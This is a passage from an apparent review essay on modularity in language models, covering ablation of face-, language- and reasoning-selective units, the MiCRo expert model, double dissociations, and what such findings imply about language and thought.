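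The face cluster shows how such a map can be used. When Han and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images, the model could no longer identify faces but could still recognize bodies, scenes and objects. When they pushed 15% of the face units towards the activity typical of faces, the model reported a face in nearly every image. They report no such test for language or reasoning, and they note that they did not check how far the sets of units for different kinds of reasoning overlap.

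A spatial penalty determines where similar units lie, but it doesn't necessarily make them more specialized. A version of Topo-Omni trained without the penalty reproduced the responses of the human visual areas about as well as the version trained with it. The penalty seems mainly to have grouped the selective units together, which lets a researcher suppress or stimulate a whole patch at once.

### Four experts modelled on brain networks

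A more forceful approach gives a model separate parts from the start and assigns each a role. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, MiCRo, by copying every layer of a finished language model four times. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of the four copies, called experts. Because a token passes through only one expert per layer, the model does about as much computation per token as the original, though it uses far more memory. Tokens can still attend to earlier tokens that went to other experts, so information can pass between experts.

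The four experts correspond to brain networks. The language expert stands for the language network, the logic expert for the multiple demand network, and the social expert for the theory-of-mind network. The world expert stands for the default mode network. Since all four begin as identical copies, training has to make them different, which it does in three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 problems in logic, social understanding and world knowledge, most with step-by-step solutions by OpenAI's o1 model. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each part of a solution with one of the four experts. During training, each token went to the expert on its label, and only the experts' weights changed.
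2. The researchers froze the experts and trained only the routers, on the same problems, to choose an expert without seeing the labels.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, again without labels.

The division survived the third stage, although that stage had about 300 times as many examples and nothing in it enforced the roles. In a sense, this is the opposite of emergent modularity, because GPT-4o's labels created the division and ordinary training preserved it. One pattern did emerge without labels. The labels had assigned each token to the same expert in every layer, but the routers sent most tokens to the language expert in early layers, whatever the topic, and increasingly sent them to the other three in later layers.

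EPFL, where much of the team works, illustrates the routing with an example in which Emma wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends but knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to admit he is struggling. The router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about Jake's situation to the social expert. In a test with 1,000 short sentences, the probability of choosing the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states. A router could achieve this correlation by recognizing words such as "proud" and "knows", so the result does not show that the social expert reasons about minds.

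### Removing an expert

When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the logic expert from MiCRo, the model did much worse on two sets of maths problems. Removing the social expert slightly improved its maths scores. Removing the language expert caused large losses on most tasks, much as ablating language-selective units did in ordinary models. MiCRo therefore does not provide a double dissociation between language and reasoning either.

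The loss in maths after removing the logic expert is less surprising than it would be in an ordinary model, because the routers send most of the tokens in a maths problem to that expert. Without it, those tokens go to experts with little training on such problems. The loss confirms that the design worked. The effects were less selective on broader tests, where removing the world expert also hurt performance on social questions.

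Researchers can also use MiCRo to check the localizers, because they know in advance where its specialized parts are. The arithmetic localizer mostly found units in the logic expert, as it should. The language localizer selected more units from the language expert in early layers but more from the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localizer was poor at finding the social expert, though better in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. Because it can miss a part built for social reasoning, its failure to find theory-of-mind units in ordinary models is weaker evidence that those models lack them.

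### Better reasoning or better control?

AlKhamissi and colleagues say MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models on reasoning tests. They compared it with an undivided model and a model whose four experts had no assigned roles, all trained on the same data. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

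| Original model | Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | undivided | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | experts without roles | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | undivided | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | experts without roles | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

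Assigning roles to the experts mostly made up for what the model lost by being split. Roles helped most on GSM8K, where MiCRo scored 4 to 6 points higher than the version whose experts had no roles. The undivided model still beat MiCRo on three of the four tests at 1 billion parameters and on all four at 3 billion. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, but the 3.2-point gap on MMLU is not.

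MiCRo does better in other comparisons. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the 1-billion-parameter version averaged 26.8% on the four tests, against 25.4% for the undivided model. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* also reports higher scores after removing an unhelpful expert, such as the social expert in maths. For MMLU and BBH, however, the reported score is the best from removing any one expert or none, which raises the result even if the differences are due to chance.

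Topo-Omni did not benefit from separation either. It scored 43.8% on a test that combines images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for the version without the spatial penalty and 43.4% for the original model. None of these experiments shows that separate parts make a model reason better. But all the models are small, using at most about 3 billion parameters per token, and separation might matter more in models that have more abilities to keep apart.

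The clearer gains are in interpretability and control, because a user can see which expert handled each word and can switch one off. Without its social expert, MiCRo gave logical but unsympathetic answers to personal questions. Badr AlKhamissi, who led the work, told EPFL that users of ordinary models can get similar effects by asking for a more social answer, whereas MiCRo's users change the model itself. The evidence for this kind of steering is a set of example answers, so it is unclear whether it works more reliably than a prompt.

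Dividing a model into separate parts can also reduce the resources needed to run it, if each part works without the others. Many large models contain experts, mainly to save computation, but those experts don't usually work well in small groups. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* describes EMO, a model from the Allen Institute with 128 experts. EMO scored 12.0 on GSM8K with all its experts and 12.2 with only 16, while a standard mixture-of-experts model fell to 4.9 with half its experts. A single worked example was enough to choose which of EMO's experts to keep.

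## What separable units can and cannot show

Han and colleagues conclude that language models separate language from reasoning much as the brain does, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* finds no single network for formal language. Researchers looking for theory-of-mind units mostly found none. The implications for language and thought depend partly on why these results differ.

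### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares six of the main experiments by method and result.

| Study | Parameters | Units | Selection | Ablation | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language localizer | up to 13 billion | residual-stream coordinates | top 1% or fewer by *t*, sentences against non-words | zero | random units | English collapses; no separate test of reasoning |
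| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1.5 to 7.2 billion | residual-stream coordinates | top 1% by *t*, grammatical against ungrammatical | zero | random units | kinds of agreement share units; most other rules share few |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 3 to 90 billion | residual-stream coordinates | top 1% by *t*, hard against easy sums and false beliefs against false photographs | zero | random units and lowest *t* | no separate units for either ability |
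| Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle | 2 to 8 billion | connections between heads and MLP blocks | smallest circuit with 85% faithfulness | counterfactual, outside the circuit | circuits for other tasks | little overlap anywhere; some separation in what circuits can do |
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 billion | MLP neurons | top 0.1% by estimated effect on the answer | counterfactual; zero and mean in one model | neurons for other domains | four largely separate domains, social reasoning least clearly |
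| Armstrong and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | MLP neurons | top 2% by share of activity | zero | random neurons | languages and code separate; school subjects do not |

Only Han and colleagues found a clear division between kinds of reasoning. Their study differs from the others in almost every column of the table, so we can't tell from the table alone which difference matters. But some explanations for why their result differs from the circuit study's are more likely than others.

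Instruction tuning is an unlikely explanation. Han and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned and the models in the circuit study were not, but both papers cite evidence that this training mostly strengthens circuits a model already has.

Scale is more plausible, because a larger model has more room for specialized parts. However, the division that Han and colleagues found doesn't clearly sharpen between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for arithmetic and grammar did poorly on each other's tasks in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to show some separation.

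The cutoff probably matters more. Han and colleagues kept only the most influential 0.1% of neurons. A circuit with 85% faithfulness must reproduce most of the model's performance, so it also includes weaker connections, up to about 3% of the total. When Han and colleagues widened their cutoff to 5%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times as high as overlap between them. In the circuit study, two formal tasks also overlapped about 1.4 times as much as a formal task and a functional one (0.15 against 0.11). The ratios match by coincidence, since one is based on neurons and the other on connections, but together they suggest that the division blurs in both studies once the selected sets are large enough. Hanna and his co-authors acknowledge that a different threshold could change their results.

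Both studies also found a clearer division in what the selected parts do than in which parts were selected, so their results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Even with the 5% cutoff, overwriting one domain's neurons lowered scores 2.6 times as much within that domain as outside it. In the circuit study, formal circuits did other formal tasks better than functional ones, although they shared few connections.

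The choice of tasks could explain part of the gap too. Han and colleagues' eight language tasks include close versions of all five formal tasks in the circuit study, and they took the Wug test and the category-name task directly from it. Their other three tasks all test agreement between a noun and a determiner such as "this" or "those". In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, contrasts of that kind shared 69% of their units, which corresponds to an intersection over union of about 53%. Suppose the three tasks overlap as much in the larger models. Eight tasks make 28 pairs, with an average overlap of 9.9%, so the remaining 25 pairs would average

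(28 × 9.9% − 3 × 53%) / 25 ≈ 4.7%

That is less than half the published average but nearly five times the 1.0% overlap between language and other domains. Near-duplicate tasks may therefore account for some of the figure for language, but not all of it.

Researchers could separate the effect of scale from that of the cutoff by running Han and colleagues' procedure on the five smaller models, using only tasks that all the models can solve. If the small models show the same division at 0.1%, the cutoff explains most of the gap. If they show little division at any cutoff, scale or something related to it is responsible. The reverse test, finding circuits in the larger models, would take too much memory and computation with current methods. Either test should also split each task's examples in half and measure the overlap between the results from the two halves, to show how low an overlap of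 10% is.

### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

The measure used to rank units can also change the result, even with the same models and texts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested several supposed parallels between models and brains in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One test concerned neurons specific to Chinese or English. They scored each MLP neuron by its activity times its gradient on matched sentences in the two languages, much as Zhang and colleagues scored parameters. They then set the top neurons for one language to zero and measured how much the error rose on new sentences in both languages.

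Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In 12 of the models, removing the English neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese, so only five showed a full double dissociation.

A difference in fragility could produce this lopsided result. Suppose removing either set of neurons does an extra *s* of damage to its own language, and an extra *f* to Chinese because Chinese is easier to damage than English. The measured preference would then be *s* + *f* for the Chinese neurons and *s* − *f* for the English ones. In Phi-3.5-mini these figures are 9.1 and 0.2, which would make *s* about 4.7 and *f* about 4.5. The English neurons would show almost no preference only because the two effects nearly cancel. Adding the two figures removes *f*, and Wu and colleagues found that this sum was reliably above zero in every model.

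But fragility can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the languages. With this ranking, the effect was reliable in seven of nine models for Chinese and seven of nine for English. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, although the researchers describe it as flipping. Perhaps the neurons with the largest effect on English also matter for text in general, while the neurons most active on English are more specific to it. With only 44 sentences per language, the test may also have missed small effects.

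This test compares two languages, so it does not measure whether language is separate from reasoning. It does point to a check missing from the work on reasoning. Han and colleagues varied the cutoff and the kind of ablation but ranked neurons by only one measure of importance. Repeating their analysis with another measure would be most useful for social reasoning, where the ablation evidence is already weak.

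### From a double dissociation to a module

Even if every measure agreed, a double dissociation might not mean that a model has separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* says that when one patient has trouble with one category of material and another patient with a different category, neuropsychologists usually infer that a healthy mind has a specialized module for each. The commentary argues that they should not apply this reasoning uncritically to any disorder.

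Plaut (1995) gives a counterexample in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. Brain damage can make abstract words harder to read than concrete ones, or the reverse. Plaut damaged a neural network that pronounces words by way of their meanings and found both patterns, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word.

*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happens in a network with feed-forward connections, which carry activity from a word's spelling towards its meaning, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefit more from the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impairs performance more on abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections impairs it more on concrete words.

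The dissociation shows that the network has two sets of connections with different functions. It would be a mistake to call them the abstract module and the concrete module, because the network uses both sets to process both kinds of word.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. In Plaut's network, equally severe lesions to the same connections could have different effects, and some produced the opposite deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the two ends of a bell curve. For example, if lesions harm reading and arithmetic equally on average, but the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 5 points, about 23 out of 1,000 lesions will harm reading at least 10 points more than arithmetic, and about 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who saw one lesion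 from each group could easily mistake them for evidence of two modules.

Searches for lesions that imitate a particular kind of aphasia are open to this objection because they try many lesions and keep those that produce the desired result. Han and colleagues' experiment is much less open to it. They selected neurons with one task, tested them on other tasks, and averaged the results over 2,070 combinations, so a few chance results cannot explain the division.

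Plaut's network is a more serious challenge, because grammar and arithmetic could also use the same machinery to different degrees. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Han and colleagues' smallest sets of neurons, where overwriting the language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning. Overwriting the larger sets also considerably impaired other domains, which looks more like a difference of degree.

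The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that double dissociations do not, as a general principle, reliably reveal the structure of a mind, and that researchers must judge each case alongside other evidence. Double dissociations are still useful evidence. In a model, researchers can also trace what input the disabled units receive and where their output goes.

### Separate directions in shared units

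Two functions can also be separable even when their units overlap. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found that lesions for two types of aphasia shared many attention heads. It also tested steering, which changes a model's activity without disabling any part of it. The researchers gave models transcripts from people with one type of aphasia and from healthy speakers, and averaged the residual stream for each group. They then added the difference between the averages to a model's residual stream while it wrote.

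A classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, but in only 1 of 139 answers when the same models were lesioned instead. The steering directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, with a typical cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). After the researchers removed what both types had in common with aphasia in general, the remaining parts pointed away from each other. Adding only the remaining Wernicke part made the classifier detect Wernicke's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task.

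The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of speech, even though the heads that produce them overlap heavily. The difference may be more in style than in how language works, since the directions come from transcripts. But a search for separate units would miss such a direction, as it would miss the general signal for grammaticality, so low separation between units is weak evidence that a model mixes two abilities.

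### A microprocessor with Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand, the 3,510-transistor chip used in the Apple I and an early Atari console. They simulated the chip, removed transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, so a researcher might call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

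These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that one game happens to need while starting up, so none of them is specialized for a game. The chip does have modules, including an arithmetic unit, an instruction decoder and registers that hold numbers, but they correspond to steps of computation rather than to the behaviours the researchers tested. A language model could likewise be highly modular without one module for grammar and another for social reasoning.

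The transistors' selectivity was also misleading. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of those shown in the paper was directly involved in setting that brightness. Their responses probably reflected different stages of the game. Language-selective units may similarly respond more to familiar words than to language as such.

The same gap appears in language models. When Wu and colleagues forced the most selective neurons for a concept to be active, the model's output got worse but did not turn to that concept. Changing the activity along a direction across many units did make the model write about the concept. Selectivity was also weaker on new material. In one representative model, the difference in a neuron's response was about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to select it, but only about 2 on others.

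Han and colleagues' method avoids the most obvious of these mistakes. They test the selected neurons on other tasks in the same domain, which is like checking whether a transistor needed for Donkey Kong also matters for similar games. Their minimal pairs also isolate a narrower function than starting a video game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Han and colleagues' tests show that the selected neurons have effects across a domain, but not what the neurons compute.

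### Three strengths of modularity

Researchers use "modular" for claims of different strength. The weakest is specialization, which means that some units matter more to one domain than to others. Separability is stronger and means that either domain can fail while the other still works. Independence is the strongest and means that the domains are self-contained systems that exchange only results.

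There is good evidence for specialization. Han and colleagues found it for all four of their domains in all six models, though their evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues found it for Chinese, Spanish, English and computer code, but not for exam subjects. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language localizer adds less support because they did not test reasoning separately.

The evidence for separability is narrower, because it rests mainly on the zero and mean ablations that Han and colleagues ran in one model. These ablations could impair language and formal reasoning separately, though the losses were modest. Physical and social reasoning stayed mostly intact when the neurons specialized for them were ablated, so a model may have specialized neurons for a domain and still perform well without them.

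None of the experiments establishes independence. Independence is hard to achieve in a transformer because every layer reads from the same residual stream, so a reasoning neuron can use information about grammar. Han and colleagues' sets do not include the attention heads that carry information between tokens. They leave it to future work to trace how a language system would pass its output to a reasoning system.

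Researchers could start by running a model on "132 − 129" and on the same problem in words, then copying the arithmetic neurons' input from one run into the other. If these neurons receive only the quantities and the operation, the swap should not change the answer. Changes to the language neurons that leave the quantities intact should not affect the arithmetic neurons either. Models split digits and words into different numbers of tokens, so the researchers would first have to match up the relevant positions.

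Brain alignment cannot replace such tests. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that similarity between model and brain activity cannot show whether two stages of processing are separable. It proposes comparing patients to models known to lack a particular component. For example, comparing text-only models with models trained on speech could help test whether people have separate routes for reading by spelling and by sound.

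### What follows for language and thought

Specialization alone is weak evidence about whether thought depends on language, because two abilities can use different units even when one depends on the other. For example, if a model works out what a sentence means before it reasons about the situation, its grammar units and reasoning units can be different even though the reasoning fails without the grammar.

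Separability would show more, because a model that reached the right conclusion in broken English would not need intact grammar to reason. Similarly, Varley and colleagues' patients could calculate even when they could not tell from a sentence who had killed the lion. Han and colleagues give a single example of a model that fits this pattern, involving a rubber band.

Most of their tests also require an immediate answer. Current reasoning models often generate long chains of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Damage to language neurons could corrupt those steps and cause reasoning errors, even if it leaves immediate answers intact. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the ablations with models that reason at length and score the final answers separately from the grammar of the text.

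Even if a fully developed system's other abilities were independent of language, that would not show how they developed. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that language can help to build other abilities and then, as people gain experience, come to be processed in specialized brain areas. They are responding to Fedorenko and her co-authors, who see language mainly as a tool for communication and hold that thought does not depend on it.

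Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, is their clearest example. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with it, but adults who lose language through aphasia do not show pronounced deficits. Language may therefore help children develop the ability without being necessary once they have it. Lupyan and colleagues make a similar argument about exact numbers. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. On this view, words give people ready-made concepts that few could invent alone.

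They also cite evidence that adults still use language while they reason. Some people with aphasia do worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning tests, and interfering with healthy people's use of language makes it harder for them to learn rules. This conflicts with a strong reading of the results from Kean and colleagues, whose patients reasoned well despite severe aphasia. Strokes often damage tissue beyond the language areas, so a reasoning deficit in aphasia need not come from the loss of language. But a few patients who reason well cannot show that language makes no difference to anyone's reasoning.

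Language models are a useful test of the developmental argument because they learn from language. If their grammar and reasoning neurons are separable, then abilities learned from text can end up in separate parts of a system, so separability in an adult brain doesn't show that thought developed without language. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that a model's ability to diagnose patients can depend on language even if it uses different circuits from noun-verb agreement.

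The models don't show that language was necessary, though. Text may simply have been their main source of information, and it includes equations and code as well as ordinary sentences. Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with sophisticated theory of mind, analogies, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

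Researchers could also select language and reasoning neurons in copies of a single model saved during training. If reasoning relied on the language neurons at first and on others later, that would support the idea that language helps to build abilities that later separate from it. The idea would have weaker support if the two sets of neurons were distinct from the moment the model could solve the reasoning tasks.

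### Is convergence evidence?

Han and colleagues respond to doubts about what a dissociation in a model can show by pointing out that the division resembles the one in the brain. When a trait evolves separately in distantly related species, as echolocation did in bats and in whales and dolphins, biologists take that as a sign that the trait is useful. Evolution and next-word training are very different processes, so a division that both produce may be a general solution to the problem of intelligence.

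They distinguish functional specialization from other features of the brain. A child who loses one hemisphere to surgery for epilepsy can develop nearly normal cognition, so having two hemispheres is not essential. In some people, language depends mainly on the right hemisphere, with no apparent disadvantage. Functional specialization varies much less between people, which makes it a better candidate for something intelligence requires.

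This argument addresses part of the microprocessor objection. A Donkey Kong transistor is an accident of one chip's design, and there is no reason to expect a counterpart in a different design. In Han and colleagues' study, however, the same pairs of tasks tended to share neurons across six models from four families, and a chance dissociation would not recur so consistently.

The comparison with bats and dolphins overstates the evidence, however, because language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas bats did not learn echolocation from dolphins. That text may already reflect how people divide up knowledge, with equations in one place and conversations about feelings in another. The six models also have similar architectures and probably learned from much of the same material, so they are not six independent cases. Han and colleagues also chose the four domains in advance from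 neuroscience. When Yu and colleagues grouped neurons without using those domains, they mostly found groups that corresponded to kinds of text.

Convergence would be more convincing if models matched a division in the brain that researchers had not built into their tasks. Syllogisms could test this, because Han and colleagues grouped them with arithmetic although the two engage different brain areas. If the models' neurons for syllogisms were mostly separate from those for arithmetic, the resemblance would extend beyond the categories the researchers started with. The test would need new pairs of syllogisms that differ in their premises, because the current pairs differ only in the question. Han and colleagues also propose using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to check the prediction.
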